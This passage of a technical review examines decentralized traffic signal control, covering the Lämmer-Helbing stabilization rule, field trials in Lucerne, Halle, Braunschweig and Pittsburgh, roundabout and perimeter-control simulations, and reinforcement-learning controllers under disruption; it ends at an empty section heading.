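In the two-intersection example, the critical size for street 3 at 120 seconds is 0.3 × 120, or 36 vehicles. This figure includes cars that will arrive during a 5-second changeover and 36 seconds of clearing, so the changeover has to begin after 79 seconds of red. By then, about 24 cars are waiting on street 3, and four cars remain on street 2. A clearing policy would serve those four first. The stabilization rule interrupts them, so street 4 starts to receive traffic 21 seconds earlier, not counting the changeover. When Lämmer and Helbing reran the two intersections under the combined rules, with the inflows that had caused the instability,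 the queues settled into a regular pattern.

Max pressure would avoid the trap differently, because it accounts for the road ahead. After 20 seconds of the cycle, 10 cars are waiting on street 2 and 6 on street 3. Street 2 has a pressure of 10 × 0.5 = 5. Because street 4 is empty, street 3 has a pressure of 6 × 1 = 6, so it gets the green light.

Engineers have also found local rules designed for this one network. *Controller design for flow networks of switched servers with setup times* (Lefeber, 2008) studies a version in which a single stream of jobs passes through machine A, twice through machine B and then through A again. Lefeber chose the desired cycle for the whole network, derived a central controller that steers towards it, and then found rules that each machine could follow by counting its own jobs. *Designs of optimal switching feedback decentralized control policies for re-entrant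 queueing networks* (Feoktistova, Matveev and colleagues) gives a distributed rule that brings the network to its best cycle from any starting state. In both cases the machines run without a central controller, but the designers worked out the target by looking at the whole network. Lefeber left open what happens if the arrival rate varies or the network changes.

### How much traffic the rule can handle

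The stabilization rule can work only if each street's maximum green time is long enough for the traffic that arrives on average during T, and if all the green times and changeovers fit into T:

green time for each street ≥ T · Q / (saturation flow)

sum of all changeovers and green times ≤ T

Utilization, u, is the sum of Q divided by saturation flow over all the streets. Putting the first inequality into the second gives

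sum of changeovers ≤ (1 − u) · T

If each of the four changeovers takes 5 seconds and T is 120 seconds, then 20 ≤ (1 − u) · 120, so utilization u can be at most 0.83. Lämmer and Helbing's test intersection had two one-lane side approaches carrying 180 vehicles per hour each and two two-lane main approaches carrying a varying load. At 1,140 vehicles per hour on each main approach, each side approach needs 12 seconds of green and each main approach needs 38. With the changeovers, this fills the 120 seconds exactly. At 900 vehicles per hour, utilization is 0.7 and the controller has 16 seconds left to extend green phases or switch more often.

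A fixed-time signal with cycle length T must meet the same condition. The local rules therefore handle at least as much traffic as a stable fixed cycle of that length, but the calculation doesn't show that they can handle more.

It also depends on engineers supplying the average arrivals on every street, and on average demand staying below capacity. Like the priority index, it assumes that turning shares are known and do not respond to the signals, and that a queue never blocks the intersection behind it. The last assumption is awkward because Lämmer and Helbing limited queues partly to prevent such blockages, known as spillback. Their simulations can't show how well the rule works once spillback has begun.

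Lämmer and Helbing also work out the condition for one intersection at a time. They write only that their method "should stabilize" a network that meets the condition, and their direct evidence for networks comes from simulations. The condition could plausibly extend to a network because every street is guaranteed enough green time for its average traffic, so the timing at a neighbouring intersection can delay its cars but can't reduce that green time.

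### What the simulations found

At the single intersection, Lämmer and Helbing compared four methods while they increased the traffic on the main street. The fixed-time signal had a 120-second cycle and divided its green time in proportion to the load on each approach. With evenly spaced arrivals, the priority index alone produced shorter queues than the fixed cycle in light traffic. Above a utilization of about 0.6 it became unstable, because it gave the wide main street priority too often and the side streets too little service. This instability can occur at a single intersection, so it is separate from the Kumar-Seidman problem. The stabilization rule alone remained stable but always produced longer queues than the fixed cycle. Combining the index with the stabilization rule produced shorter queues than the fixed cycle at every level of traffic.

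Neither rule would have been worth installing alone, but they work together because the stabilization rule guarantees the side streets a minimum green time and the index uses the remaining time to reduce waiting. When vehicles in a further test arrived in platoons of random size at random intervals, the fixed-time signal did worse than before because its green phases were sometimes too short and sometimes too long. The combined method had shorter and less variable queues.

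The fixed cycle was not a strong baseline in light traffic. At a utilization of 0.3, the stability condition would allow a cycle as short as 29 seconds, so drivers at a signal with a 120-second cycle waited much longer than a fixed schedule requires.

Kühnel, Thunig and Nagel (2018), in *Implementing an adaptive traffic signal control algorithm in an agent-based transport simulation*, rebuilt the single-intersection test in other software. The priority index again failed at around 0.6, and all the methods failed at 0.833, as the condition predicts. The combination was best at most, but not all, levels of traffic. Kühnel and colleagues suspect that using time steps of one second instead of half a second explains some of the differences from the original results.

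Lämmer and Helbing's larger test used their irregular network of 81 intersections, a nine-by-nine grid. At each intersection, 80% of vehicles went straight, 10% turned left and 10% turned right. The combined rules, with a desired interval of 90 seconds and a maximum of 150, produced substantially shorter queues than a fixed 90-second cycle. The advantage was larger than at the single intersection. At 18,700 vehicles per hour entering the grid, the first intersections became overloaded and neither method could stop the queues from growing.

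The fixed-time signals were again a weak baseline. Their offsets were random rather than planned to create a green wave, and every intersection had the same cycle length regardless of traffic. Lämmer and Helbing attribute much of the gain to switching more often at the quieter intersections. A well-designed fixed plan could have achieved part of that gain.

Thunig, Kühnel and Nagel (2019), in *Adaptive traffic signal control for real-world scenarios in agent-based transport simulations*, made a fairer comparison after adapting the method to ordinary streets. The 2008 version gave only one approach a green light at a time, which wastes much of a real intersection's capacity, so they let compatible movements run together. They also replaced the known arrival rates with estimates from detectors. When demand exceeded capacity, the spare time in the green-time formula became negative, which shortened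 the green phases when traffic was heaviest. They fixed this by limiting the spare time to zero or more, and an overloaded signal then settled into a regular cycle, like a fixed-time signal.

They then simulated about 33,000 commuters and 22 signalized intersections in the German city of Cottbus. Compared with a fixed-time plan with optimized offsets, the adapted method reduced total delay by about 35%. Actuated signals, which kept the plan's phase order and adjusted only the length of each phase, reduced it by 32%. Most of the improvement therefore came from simply responding to approaching cars, which a much simpler local controller can do. At one three-way intersection, the actuated signals even had shorter waits, because the existing plan gave one movement a green light in two phases and the adapted method allowed it only one.

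## Do self-organizing signals do better on real streets?

Trials in Switzerland, Germany and the United States have found shorter waits with newer signals that make their own decisions. In the Swiss and German trials, the new methods were compared with signals that already responded to traffic, not with a fixed schedule. The trials were small, though, and none compared the new signals with a central computer that planned for the whole area from the same live data, so they are better evidence for good responsive control than for making decisions locally.

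### Two intersections in Lucerne

About 18,000 vehicles and 700 buses a day use Tribschenstrasse, a street in the Swiss city of Lucerne, and more buses drive to and from a nearby depot. The buses had priority at the lights and came so often that pedestrians sometimes waited a very long time to cross. *Praxistest in Luzern zeigt* (Karrer, Bartsch and colleagues, 2021) describes how the city tried to ease this conflict by installing a system called Selbst-Steuerung ("self-control") at two intersections. Stefan Lämmer, who developed the previous sections' method with Helbing, is one of the article's five authors and a founder of Lumisera, the company behind the system.

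The software at each intersection generates about 10,000 possible schedules every second. Each schedule covers the next two minutes, and the software scores it by a weighted sum of waiting times and stops. It follows the best one until a change in traffic makes another one better. The two intersections have no common cycle. They exchange forecasts of arriving vehicles and the amount of free space on the road between them, using less than 100 bytes per second.

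ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, evaluated the trial over two weeks in January 2020. The old system, VS-PLUS, ran in the first week and self-control in the second. VS-PLUS also used live traffic data, but it chose green times and the order of phases by if-then rules that engineers had written in advance for each intersection. Karrer and colleagues call it well configured and up to date, so it was a much stronger baseline than the fixed 120-second cycle in Lämmer and Helbing's simulation.

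Genser, Neuenschwander and Kouvelas (2020), in *Wirkungsanalyse Selbst-Steuerung*, give the average waits at each intersection:

| Road users | First intersection | Second intersection | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buses | 4 s → 3 s | 12 s → 6 s | 6 s → 4 s |
| Pedestrians | 31 s → 22 s | 35 s → 34 s | 35 s → 30 s |
| Cars | 35 s → 29 s | 37 s → 23 s | 35 s → 27 s |

On average, no group lost time, but the gains were uneven. Pedestrians gained 9 seconds at the first intersection and only 1 at the second, where cars and buses gained most. Pedestrians probably noticed the drop in long waits more than these average gains. According to Karrer and colleagues, the number of pedestrians who waited more than 60 seconds after pressing the button fell by 75%.

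The advantage for cars was largest when traffic was heavy. During the Tuesday evening peak, the average wait at the second intersection fell from 67 seconds to 32, and at one of its signals from 120 seconds to 49. These figures compare one Tuesday evening with the next, so they are less certain than the weekly averages.

Genser and colleagues also counted "hard" stops, in which the first car reaches the light less than five seconds after the green ends and the driver has to brake sharply. On weekdays these fell by 26%, from 7,499 to 5,584. But they rose by 8% to 16% at three of the 13 signals. The researchers suspect that buses on the main road caused some of the increase, because giving them priority can cut short a green light on a side street.

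Each system ran for only one week, so any other difference between the two weeks would make self-control look better or worse than it is. The weather was stable, there was no snow, and the schools were not on holiday. Hourly traffic counts were almost identical in the two weeks, so lighter traffic is unlikely to explain the shorter waits. Genser and colleagues also checked the data for faulty detectors and excluded nine. The evaluation did not cover cyclists.

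The two systems also differed in equipment. The intersections already had 45 vehicle detectors, and the city added nine for self-control, up to 180 metres before the stop line. Karrer and colleagues consider the comparison fair because both systems had to meet the same requirements in the same traffic. That is reasonable for a city deciding whether to buy the whole package. But to judge whether the method itself is better, we would also need to know how VS-PLUS would have done with rules that used the nine extra detectors.

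The vendor did not carry out the measurements, which counts in the trial's favour, but the evaluation was not fully independent of the vendor. Two of the 2021 article's five authors founded Lumisera, and a third, Alexander Genser, was the first author of ETH Zurich's evaluation. According to the article, trials still have to confirm the gains in more central places, where overload is worse and more people compete for green time.

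### How Lucerne governed its signals

Lucerne gave the software a lot of freedom over timing, but city staff had three ways to set its goals and the limits it could never break.

Every schedule must meet hard constraints, which the software cannot break to shorten waits. They take the form "if this light turns green, that one must have been red for so many seconds", and they include the clearance times between conflicting movements.

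Weights determine whose waiting matters most. If staff raise the weight of waiting at a pedestrian crossing, the software will stop cars more often to let people cross. If they raise the weight of stops along the main road, it will keep platoons of vehicles moving.

The third tool is an ordered list of rules for demands that may conflict. Karrer and colleagues give three examples: hold the green for a bus as long as it is registered, shorten a green phase when the road ahead is filling up, and give pedestrians a green within 60 seconds. The software works down the list and applies each rule as far as the earlier ones allow, so staff can settle a conflict by changing the order. Suppose a pedestrian has waited 55 seconds when a bus approaches on the main road. The pedestrian may have to wait longer than 60 seconds if the bus rule comes first, and the bus may have to stop if the pedestrian rule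 does.

These settings are the same at all hours. In a conventional system, engineers prepare different plans for morning and evening because they expect different traffic. In Lucerne, they described their priorities once, and the software worked out how to apply them to the traffic it detected.

The signals at the two intersections had to hold back cars heading for the city centre when the road there was full, so that queues would not reach back into the test area. Engineers simulated a blocked exit before the trial. Self-control held the cars back reliably, and the queue cleared faster afterwards than under the old system. Minimizing waits at each intersection separately would not have called for this delay.

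The software ran on a small industrial computer in the roadside cabinet and sent its choices to the ordinary signal controller, which checked them before carrying them out. The ordinary controller also still handled traffic safety and communication with the control room. If the new computer failed, the controller would change to a stored fixed-time plan without first setting the lights to flashing yellow. A fixed-time plan is less efficient, but it doesn't need forecasts or working detectors.

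Engineers introduced the system in steps. They first ran it for one or two hours at one intersection at a time, noted anything odd and checked the log files. After a software update, they left it on during the day, and from the third day they left it on at night too. They also collected comments from the bus company and residents.

Karrer and colleagues admit that the algorithm is a black box to its operators, who can hardly trace why it chose one schedule out of 10,000. The operators can still say what they want in terms that politicians and residents understand, and measure whether they get it. This is a form of oversight separate from the messages the two intersections use to coordinate. It has a gap, because a safety check can stop two conflicting green lights but won't stop a choice that is safe but bad. Catching such choices took a week of measurements and an outside evaluator.

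Lucerne kept the system and began looking at other sites. It also planned to make the two intersections hold back traffic according to conditions in the surrounding network, which would turn them into the local part of a layered system.

### Changing a single rule in Halle and Braunschweig

In VITAL, a project of the German Aerospace Center, researchers replaced only one part of the existing control. They worked at one intersection in Halle, with three approaches, and one in Braunschweig, with four. Both had actuated signals, which ended a green phase when the gap between two cars exceeded a set limit. Oertel, Erdmann and colleagues (2017), in *VITAL*, tried two other ways of deciding when to end it:

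- Delay-based control keeps the light green until every car that has lost time on the approach has passed.
- Cooperative control predicts when cars will arrive, using a small traffic simulation, and recalculates the best sequence of phases every second.

The minimum and maximum green times, the order of the phases and the existing priority for buses stayed the same. The researchers designed both methods for cars that transmit their position and speed, and estimated that about 20% of cars would need to transmit this data. Too few cars did in 2016, so the researchers put magnetic sensors in the road instead, usually one about 100 metres before the stop line and one just behind it.

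Each method controlled the lights for at least a week. In the first test in Halle, the new methods did so much better than the old one that the researchers looked at the old one again and found room for improvement. They adjusted it and repeated the test. Few studies improve their baseline and retest it, and this case shows how easily a new system can look better than it is when the old one has been neglected.

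The average delays per vehicle, from the second test in Halle and the only one in Braunschweig, were:

| Place and traffic | Existing control | Cooperative | Delay-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halle, light | 12.3 s | 11.5 s | 10.2 s |
| Halle, heavy | 29.4 s | 23.6 s | 15.7 s |
| Halle, all hours | 20.5 s | 17.6 s | 13.6 s |
| Braunschweig, light | 23.1 s | 20.6 s | 20.3 s |
| Braunschweig, heavy | 31.3 s | 30.4 s | 26.2 s |
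| Braunschweig, all hours | 28.4 s | 26.9 s | 24.2 s |

"Light" means hours with up to 60% of the busiest hour's traffic, and "heavy" means hours with more than 80%. Over all hours, delay-based control reduced delays by 34% in Halle and 15% in Braunschweig. In light traffic there was less to gain, because the minimum green times left little green time to redistribute.

Almost all the improvement came from one incoming road at each intersection. In Halle, delay-based control reduced the average delay on the busiest road from 41.1 seconds to 17.5, while delays on the other two changed by less than a second. In Braunschweig, long queues formed on one road when shifts changed at a car factory. Delays there fell from 54.8 seconds to 27.9, but on another road they rose from 20.3 to 22.7. A city with no such bottleneck might see much less benefit.

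Delay-based control, the simpler method, did better in both cities. It switched quickly and produced many more short cycles, whereas cooperative control looked ahead and tended to hold green phases longer. Delay-based control also ran on the existing signal controller, with no extra computer. These results, like the Cottbus simulation, suggest that more planning does not guarantee shorter waits.

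The researchers used the same new sensors to run the methods and to measure delays, and they judged delay-based control by delay, the same quantity it acts on. A sensor error could therefore affect both the control decisions and the measured results. Some sensors did miscount cars, and the researchers added software to correct for this. They did not measure how long pedestrians waited, and they did not count stops because neither intersection was part of a green wave.

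*VITAL* (Oertel, Erdmann and colleagues, 2018), a later German article on the same project, reports a long-term test. Delay-based control started running in Halle in March 2017, stopped for two weeks in January 2018, and was running again in February. Average delays stayed close to those of the short test, so the gain was not due to one unusually good week. Still, the researchers concluded only that the new methods can improve traffic or are at least no worse than good existing control. In 2017 they had warned that results from two intersections cannot be generalized.

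### Nine intersections in Pittsburgh

The 2012 pilot of Surtrac in Pittsburgh covered a network of nine intersections. Smith and colleagues, who developed the system, timed drives through the network before and after Surtrac began controlling the signals. Travel times fell by about 25% and waiting times by about 40%.

These reductions look larger than Lucerne's, but the old signals were also easier to improve on. They followed coordinated plans that engineers had prepared in advance during rush hours, and responded to detectors only at other times. The researchers also measured travel time along chosen routes, which differs from the average wait of everyone at an intersection. The percentages are therefore not a sound basis for ranking the systems.

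The pilot is better evidence than the German trials that signals can coordinate through messages on real streets, because it had nine neighbouring intersections that could each disrupt the others' timing. The system still improved traffic overall. However, the network was small compared with a city, and the developers evaluated their own product.

### Responsiveness or decentralization?

When a city replaces a fixed plan with signals like Surtrac's, the signals start responding to live traffic, and timing decisions move from an engineer's office to the intersections. Either change could explain a shorter wait afterwards.

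Suppose self-organizing signals cut the average wait from 40 seconds to 30. If a central computer with the same live data would have cut it to 31, responsiveness accounts for 9 of the 10 seconds saved and decentralization for 1. If the central computer would have cut it to 28, decentralization added 2 seconds to the wait. A before-and-after study can't distinguish these cases because it measures only the drop from 40 to 30.

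Responsiveness by itself probably matters a great deal. SCATS, in which a regional computer sets the targets, has also reduced delays and travel times compared with fixed-time or simple actuated signals.

Many simulations also change both where decisions are made and whether the signals respond to traffic. *Traffic flow on realistic road networks with adaptive traffic lights* (2010) modelled part of Melbourne's road network with real traffic data and found that self-organizing lights did better than fixed-cycle lights, with much smaller fluctuations in traffic. The model was far more realistic than Gershenson's grid, but a comparison with fixed-cycle lights alone cannot show whether the improvement came from decentralized control or from responding to traffic.

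Reztsov (2015) went further in *Self-Organizing Traffic Lights as an Upper Bound Estimate*, arguing that some "well-promoted" results with self-organizing lights need careful scrutiny and calling for a review of the computational research based on them. This criticism applies much more to the simulations than to the trials in Lucerne and Halle, where researchers measured delays in real traffic. It is a reason to give the street trials more weight, even though they are few and small.

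The Lucerne and VITAL trials avoid the confusion in one respect, because their baselines were responsive, but they hardly changed where decisions were made. In Halle and Braunschweig, all three methods controlled a single intersection using that intersection's own detectors. In Lucerne, VS-PLUS applied rules written for each intersection, and self-control replaced those rules with continuous optimization. The results are evidence that one local method can beat another, but they do not show that either would beat a central one.

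*Evaluation of a Self-organized Traffic Light Policy* (2016) offers a closer comparison, because both of the policies it tested respond to traffic. It simulated Lämmer and Helbing's method and a policy resembling SCATS, using a large amount of data from a complex real intersection. It found that a change of policy could "drastically decrease average queue lengths and waiting times", though it describes the assessment as preliminary. The two policies also have different goals, since SCATS is designed to equalize the degree of saturation and Lämmer and Helbing's method is designed to reduce waiting. A central computer that minimized waiting might have closed some or all of the gap.

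Signal control can be called "local" because each decision considers only nearby traffic or because the computer sits at the intersection. Karrer and colleagues point out that Lucerne's software could in principle run on a central server with a fast enough connection. If the server still planned each intersection separately from the same data, the lights would change at the same moments as before, and drivers would notice no difference until the connection failed. Waiting times depend on how much of the network each decision takes into account, while the computer's location matters mainly for communication delays and for what happens when something breaks.

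A fair test would therefore keep the detectors, safety constraints and weights the same and vary only the scope of the decisions. In Lucerne, for example, researchers could have compared the existing software, which planned each intersection separately and exchanged forecasts, with a program that searched for the best joint schedule for both. Alternating the two programs by day over several months would have controlled for differences between weeks. With only two intersections the results might have been almost identical, so a convincing test would need a larger network. None of the trials in Lucerne, Halle, Braunschweig or Pittsburgh made this comparison.

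Theory answers only a small part of this question. Varaiya's theorem implies that, under its assumptions, no central controller could handle more traffic than max pressure, but a central controller might still make people wait less.

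## What happens under surges, blocked roads and failed sensors?

The Lucerne trial took place in two ordinary weeks with stable weather, and cities are unlikely to block roads to test their signals. Evidence about surges, accidents and broken sensors therefore comes almost entirely from simulations. The most direct comparison for surges is *Slower but Faster* (Dailisan, Akbarzadeh and Helbing, November 2026), which simulated 16 intersections in increasingly heavy traffic and compared four kinds of traffic signal with roundabouts.

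A roundabout is about the simplest form of decentralized control. Entering drivers give way to those already in it, and the rule needs no sensors, computers or messages from the next intersection.

### Surges on two street grids

One network was a regular four-by-four grid with intersections 300 metres apart. For the other, the researchers redirected some streets diagonally at random, so that not every intersection had four arms. They multiplied the base demand of 1,472 vehicles per hour by up to three. They also added surges by switching between the resulting level and a higher one every ten minutes. At three times the base demand with the largest surges, traffic alternated between 4,416 and 5,888 vehicles per hour. Each run covered four hours, and the researchers repeated every condition ten times.

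The two conventional signal types were actuated signals and fixed-time signals with a 90-second cycle. The other two, Analytic+ and AcoLight, were self-organizing. Analytic+ is a version of Lämmer and Helbing's method that includes both the priority index and the stabilization rule. AcoLight keeps a light green until the street is empty, the road ahead is blocked or 90 seconds have passed. It then serves any street whose queue reaches back to the previous intersection. If there is none, it serves the next street in turn that has cars waiting.

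On the regular grid, roundabouts had the lowest delays at every demand level and surge size. Delays were 1.3 to 2.3 times as long under the best self-organizing signals and 2.5 to 5 times as long under fixed-time signals. Cars can enter a roundabout as soon as there is a gap, whereas a signal sometimes shows green to an empty street. Traffic on the roundabout grid with a 40 km/h speed limit moved as fast on average as traffic under actuated signals with a 50 km/h limit.

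On the irregular grid, roundabouts were also best up to twice the base demand. At three times the base, their average delay was 110 seconds in steady traffic but several hundred seconds with surges, and only 29% to 65% of vehicles finished their trips. Delays reached at most 67 and 86 seconds under the two self-organizing methods, but 611 seconds under fixed-time control, where 74% of vehicles finished. Dailisan and colleagues do not give the demand level for these last figures, but the trip counts in their supplement suggest it was three times the base. The averages include only vehicles that finished, so they understate the delay in the networks that failed.

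The trip counts for the irregular grid at three times the base demand, with the largest surges, show how far the five methods diverged:

| Control | What can interrupt a stream of traffic | Trips completed |
|---|---|---|
| Analytic+ | The priority index or the stabilization rule | 18,530 |
| AcoLight | An empty street, a blocked exit or the 90-second limit | 18,508 |
| Actuated signals | A gap in traffic or the maximum green time | 17,307 |
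| Fixed-time signals | The schedule | 14,016 |
| Roundabouts | Nothing, so entering cars must wait for a gap | 7,444 |

When one stream of cars fills the ring of a roundabout, drivers at the other entries find no gaps. Their queue can grow back to the previous roundabout and block its exit, which stops the ring there too. As the irregular grid filled from 13 vehicles per kilometre of road to about 80, average flow on its roads fell from about 260 vehicles per hour to 20. The gridlock would probably have been worse if the simulation software had not moved about 1,350 jammed vehicles per run out of the way.

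When the roundabouts collapsed depended on average demand rather than on the peaks. They began to fail at three times the base demand with small surges, and at 2.5 times with the largest. With the surges included, average demand was about 3.1 times the base in each case. A busy ten minutes did no lasting harm, presumably because the queues cleared in the quieter ten minutes that followed.

Trip times also became erratic before they became long. Near the limit, their variance grew much faster than their mean, so operators who monitored only average delays would notice the problem late.

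### Does fluctuation itself do the damage?

Surges both add traffic and make it uneven, so Dailisan and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. They call a system fragile if a fluctuating load causes more delay than a constant load with the same number of vehicles. For example, they took the delay when demand alternated between two and three times the base and subtracted the delay at a steady 2.5 times the base. Up to this level, the difference for roundabouts was within one second of zero on both grids.

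When demand on the irregular grid alternated between three and four times the base, the difference from steady demand reached 525 seconds for roundabouts and only 7 for self-organizing signals. Both figures are upper bounds, because the researchers ran no steady traffic above three times the base and had to compare an average demand of 3.5 times the base with a steady 3.0.

This makes the 525 seconds hard to interpret. An average of 3.5 is above the point of collapse, so a steady flow of the same size would probably have jammed the roundabouts too. The figure shows that the network crossed a limit, but not that fluctuation caused this. The 7 seconds are better evidence, because they include the effect of the extra traffic and are still very small.

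### Replacing some of the signals

A city would normally convert a few intersections to roundabouts at a time, so Dailisan and colleagues tested partial conversions. They ranked the intersections by betweenness centrality, which counts how many of the network's shortest routes pass through each one. They then turned the top 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 into roundabouts and left actuated signals at the rest. On the regular grid, delays fell further with each increase, by about 3% with one roundabout and 62% with sixteen.

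On the irregular grid at three times the base demand, delays in steady traffic also fell, by 2% with one roundabout, 15% with eight and 17% with twelve. But with surges of any size, delays were 11% to 49% longer with twelve roundabouts than with none. A city that tested each step only in steady traffic would have kept adding roundabouts until surges could jam the network.

The choice of intersections also mattered. The researchers picked another eight, ranked by how much traffic collected around each intersection, and six of them were also in the original eight. In steady traffic, roundabouts at the new eight made delays 4% longer instead of 15% shorter, and with surges they made delays 25% to 50% longer. The original eight performed about as well as actuated signals or better, even in the largest surges. Two intersections accounted for the difference, and examining either one alone would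 not have revealed it. Under the heaviest load, Analytic+ at every intersection still did better than any of these mixtures.

These results come from one regular and one irregular grid. The ten repetitions varied the random details of the traffic but kept the same street plan, so the figure of 3.1 applies only to that network. Drivers kept to fixed routes even when a road was jammed, and there were no pedestrians, cyclists or lorries. A software limitation kept cars in the outer lane of each ring, which probably made the roundabouts fail earlier than real ones would. The fixed-time plan was the software's default, which is a weak baseline, and no central computer adapted the signals to live traffic. The results are therefore more useful for comparing local methods with one another than for comparing local with central control.

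Experience in Switzerland supports this. Dailisan and colleagues note that many Swiss roundabouts now fill up at rush hour. Lucerne plans to replace seven of them with signals, and Ostermundigen has replaced three with signals that respond to sensors.

### The missing override

The best and the worst results in the table both came from decentralized control. At a roundabout, the priority rule stays the same however many cars are waiting. Analytic+ and AcoLight can both depart from their usual order to serve a street whose queue has grown too long. Even fixed-time signals, which did badly, give every street a turn. Where traffic engineers expect one stream to dominate a roundabout, they sometimes override the priority rule with metering signals, which stop that stream to create gaps for the other entries.

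Roundabouts and signals differ in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that the override caused the difference. A test in *Deep Reinforcement Meta-Learning and Self-Organization in Complex Systems* (Korecki, 2023) comes closer to proving that, because it changed only the settings of Analytic+. Korecki simulated an irregular part of Atlanta, first with traffic based on real data and then with generated traffic that differed from it more and more.

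With the original traffic, average travel times were 84 to 86 seconds with or without the override. In the most altered traffic, the average was 364 seconds without the override and 233 seconds with a desired interval of 120 seconds and a maximum of 240. When Korecki halved both intervals, the average rose to 1,114 seconds, three times as long as without the override.

The capacity condition for the stabilization rule suggests why. In the earlier example, halving the desired interval to 60 seconds would lower the highest utilization the rule can handle from 0.83 to 0.67. An override that takes effect too easily uses up capacity on switching just when traffic is heaviest.

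The benefit also varied. When traffic in Atlanta was altered slightly less, the setting that had worked best made travel times 5% longer than no override. On a regular grid in the Chinese city of Hangzhou, the best setting for the most altered traffic shortened travel times by only 3%. An override seems most useful on irregular networks under unusual loads. Designers need to choose its threshold as carefully as the rule it overrides.

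### Perimeter control

No local rule can detect that a whole district is filling up. In a city, the number of trips completed per minute rises with the number of vehicles on the streets up to a point. Beyond that point, vehicles obstruct one another and complete fewer trips. Traffic researchers call the curve relating average flow to average density the macroscopic fundamental diagram.

Perimeter control keeps an area from passing the peak of this curve. A central computer estimates how full the area is and lengthens the red lights on the roads leading in when the area gets close to the limit. Signals inside the area can keep following their own rules.

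Suppose a city centre holds 2,000 vehicles and 100 per minute can finish their trips, but this rate falls by one for every 50 vehicles added. For 35 minutes, 120 vehicles arrive per minute, and then arrivals fall to 80. If nothing limits entry, the centre holds about 3,010 vehicles when the surge ends, and slightly fewer than 80 per minute can finish, so the jam keeps growing. If signals at the edge admit only 100 vehicles per minute, 700 are waiting outside after 35 minutes, and that queue clears in another 35 minutes.

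Acting early matters a lot in this example. If the surge had lasted 30 minutes, the unprotected centre would have recovered by itself, but only after almost an hour and a half.

Zurich already controls traffic this way at the edge of its inner city. Dailisan and colleagues suggest that protecting a centre like this could keep its roundabouts below the critical load, though they did not simulate it. They suspect that something similar happened by accident in the network with eight well-chosen roundabouts, where the remaining signals may have held traffic back. Al Asif and colleagues cite a two-layer system for large, congested networks that combines perimeter control with max pressure, one of the local methods described earlier.

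This is layered control with a small central layer. The computer needs an estimate of how full the area is, and it controls only the signals at the boundary, so it doesn't have to calculate timings for every intersection. Drivers outside the area wait so that traffic inside can keep moving, and the roads there need space for the queue.

The limit also has to be right on unusual days, when an accident may have reduced how many vehicles the centre can hold. *Antifragile perimeter control* describes how strategies based on mathematical models can become much less effective during major disruptions, and proposes a controller that learns how much traffic to admit. When disruptions stayed the same size, this controller gradually improved relative to a method that plans ahead using a model, and its lead widened as disruptions grew.

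### Controllers that learn

That controller is trained by reinforcement learning, which means it tries different signal timings in simulated traffic and receives a reward for good results, such as short queues. Of the controllers in traffic research, learned ones are the most like AI agents, because their behaviour comes from training rather than from written rules. They may fail in situations that did not occur in training.

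*How Well Do Reinforcement Learning Approaches Cope With Disruptions* (Korecki, Dailisan and Helbing, 2023) tested popular learning methods in scenarios with large, unpredictable variations. According to a summary by Dailisan and colleagues, learned control got worse under disruption and under traffic unlike its training data, and self-organizing signals could outperform it. They also report that simple rules, including AcoLight, beat reinforcement learning in a 2026 benchmark. Dailisan and Helbing wrote that benchmark with three people who had designed AcoLight.

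In the Atlanta simulation, Korecki found travel times under Analytic+ were about half those under the best learned controller in four of five sets of traffic. On the regular grid in Hangzhou, the two had similar travel times. Korecki suspects that learned controllers have trouble with intersections that differ in the number and length of their lanes.

All these results come from one circle of researchers, and Helbing helped invent the method that Analytic+ implements. But Korecki and Helbing (2022), in *Analytically Guided Reinforcement Learning for Green It and Fluent Traffic*, also found that conventional learning methods performed better than the analytic rule, although those methods needed much more computing power. A hybrid of the two tended to perform best.

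*Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues, 2025), an independent test, found mixed results. It blocked lanes at two random places in each simulated hour. The simulated drivers behaved more realistically than those in most such simulations. They slowed down to look, changed lanes early, and sometimes took another route if they had seen or heard about the blockage.

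The researchers compared simple rules with several learned controllers on an artificial grid and on real street layouts from two German cities. The greedy rule gives a green light to the phase with the most approaching vehicles. In independent learning, each intersection learns by itself. In hierarchical learning, regional controllers set goals for the intersections below them, much as in layered control. The figures are average travel times in seconds, without and with blocked lanes:

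| Control | Grid, 16 intersections | Cologne corridor, 3 | Cologne region, 8 | Ingolstadt region, 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time | 205 → 214 | 76 → 117 | 115 → 129 | 295 → 309 |
| Max pressure | 160 → 182 | 129 → 190 | 92 → 108 | 551 → 551 |
| Greedy rule | 145 → 161 | 135 → 158 | 85 → 93 | 302 → 334 |
| Independent learning | 146 → 192 | 92 → 150 | 86 → 102 | 243 → 263 |
| Hierarchical learning | 216 → 234 | 88 → 127 | 98 → 109 | 253 → 282 |

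When lanes were blocked, traffic moved fastest under the greedy rule in two of these networks, under fixed-time signals in one, and under independent learning in the largest. Max pressure did worst in Ingolstadt, even without blockages, despite the theorem in its favour. That theorem ignores the space that queues take up.

Nguyen and colleagues consider hierarchical learning the most robust method, mainly because its performance was steadier during training. But in Ingolstadt, its travel times rose by 12% when lanes were blocked, compared with 8% for independent learning, and on the artificial grid it was slower than a fixed schedule. It also trained for 1,400 simulated hours, while independent learning trained for 100. The table's figures for learned controllers come from their best stretch of training, which favours learning in general.

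Training controllers with blocked lanes did not help them cope with blockages unless they also had an explicit way to recognize an incident. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2019), an earlier study by two of the same researchers, found that such training did help at a single intersection. One difference is that a blockage in a network also changes traffic at distant intersections, as queues spread and drivers choose other routes.

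More recent work makes a better case for learning. Xiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed the controller's reward in *Traffic Signal Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning Toward Enhanced Resilience*. According to AlphaGalileo's *AI-enabled traffic signals help urban road networks recover faster from disruption*, the reward depends on the total gap between the network's performance after a disruption and its normal performance, so the controller has to limit both how far performance falls and how long it takes to recover. The researchers tested the controller with minor, moderate and severe disruptions on standard models of Sioux Falls and Anaheim. The simulated travellers also learned from experience, adjusting their departure times.

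*LightSim* (2026) reports that a learned controller beat fixed-time signals and max pressure at every level of demand, and that its lead grew with congestion. The test covered only one intersection, so queues could not spread and block others, and its version of max pressure did worse than even the fixed-time signals.

Combining pressure rules with learned controllers may matter more than choosing between them. *Generalized Phase Pressure Control Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2025) tested a simple pressure rule that came close to or beat some learned controllers in two smaller networks. Learned controllers that used the same measure of pressure beat every other method tested. Three years earlier, Korecki and Helbing's hybrid had also suggested that combining the two could help.

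### Lost sensors and lost messages

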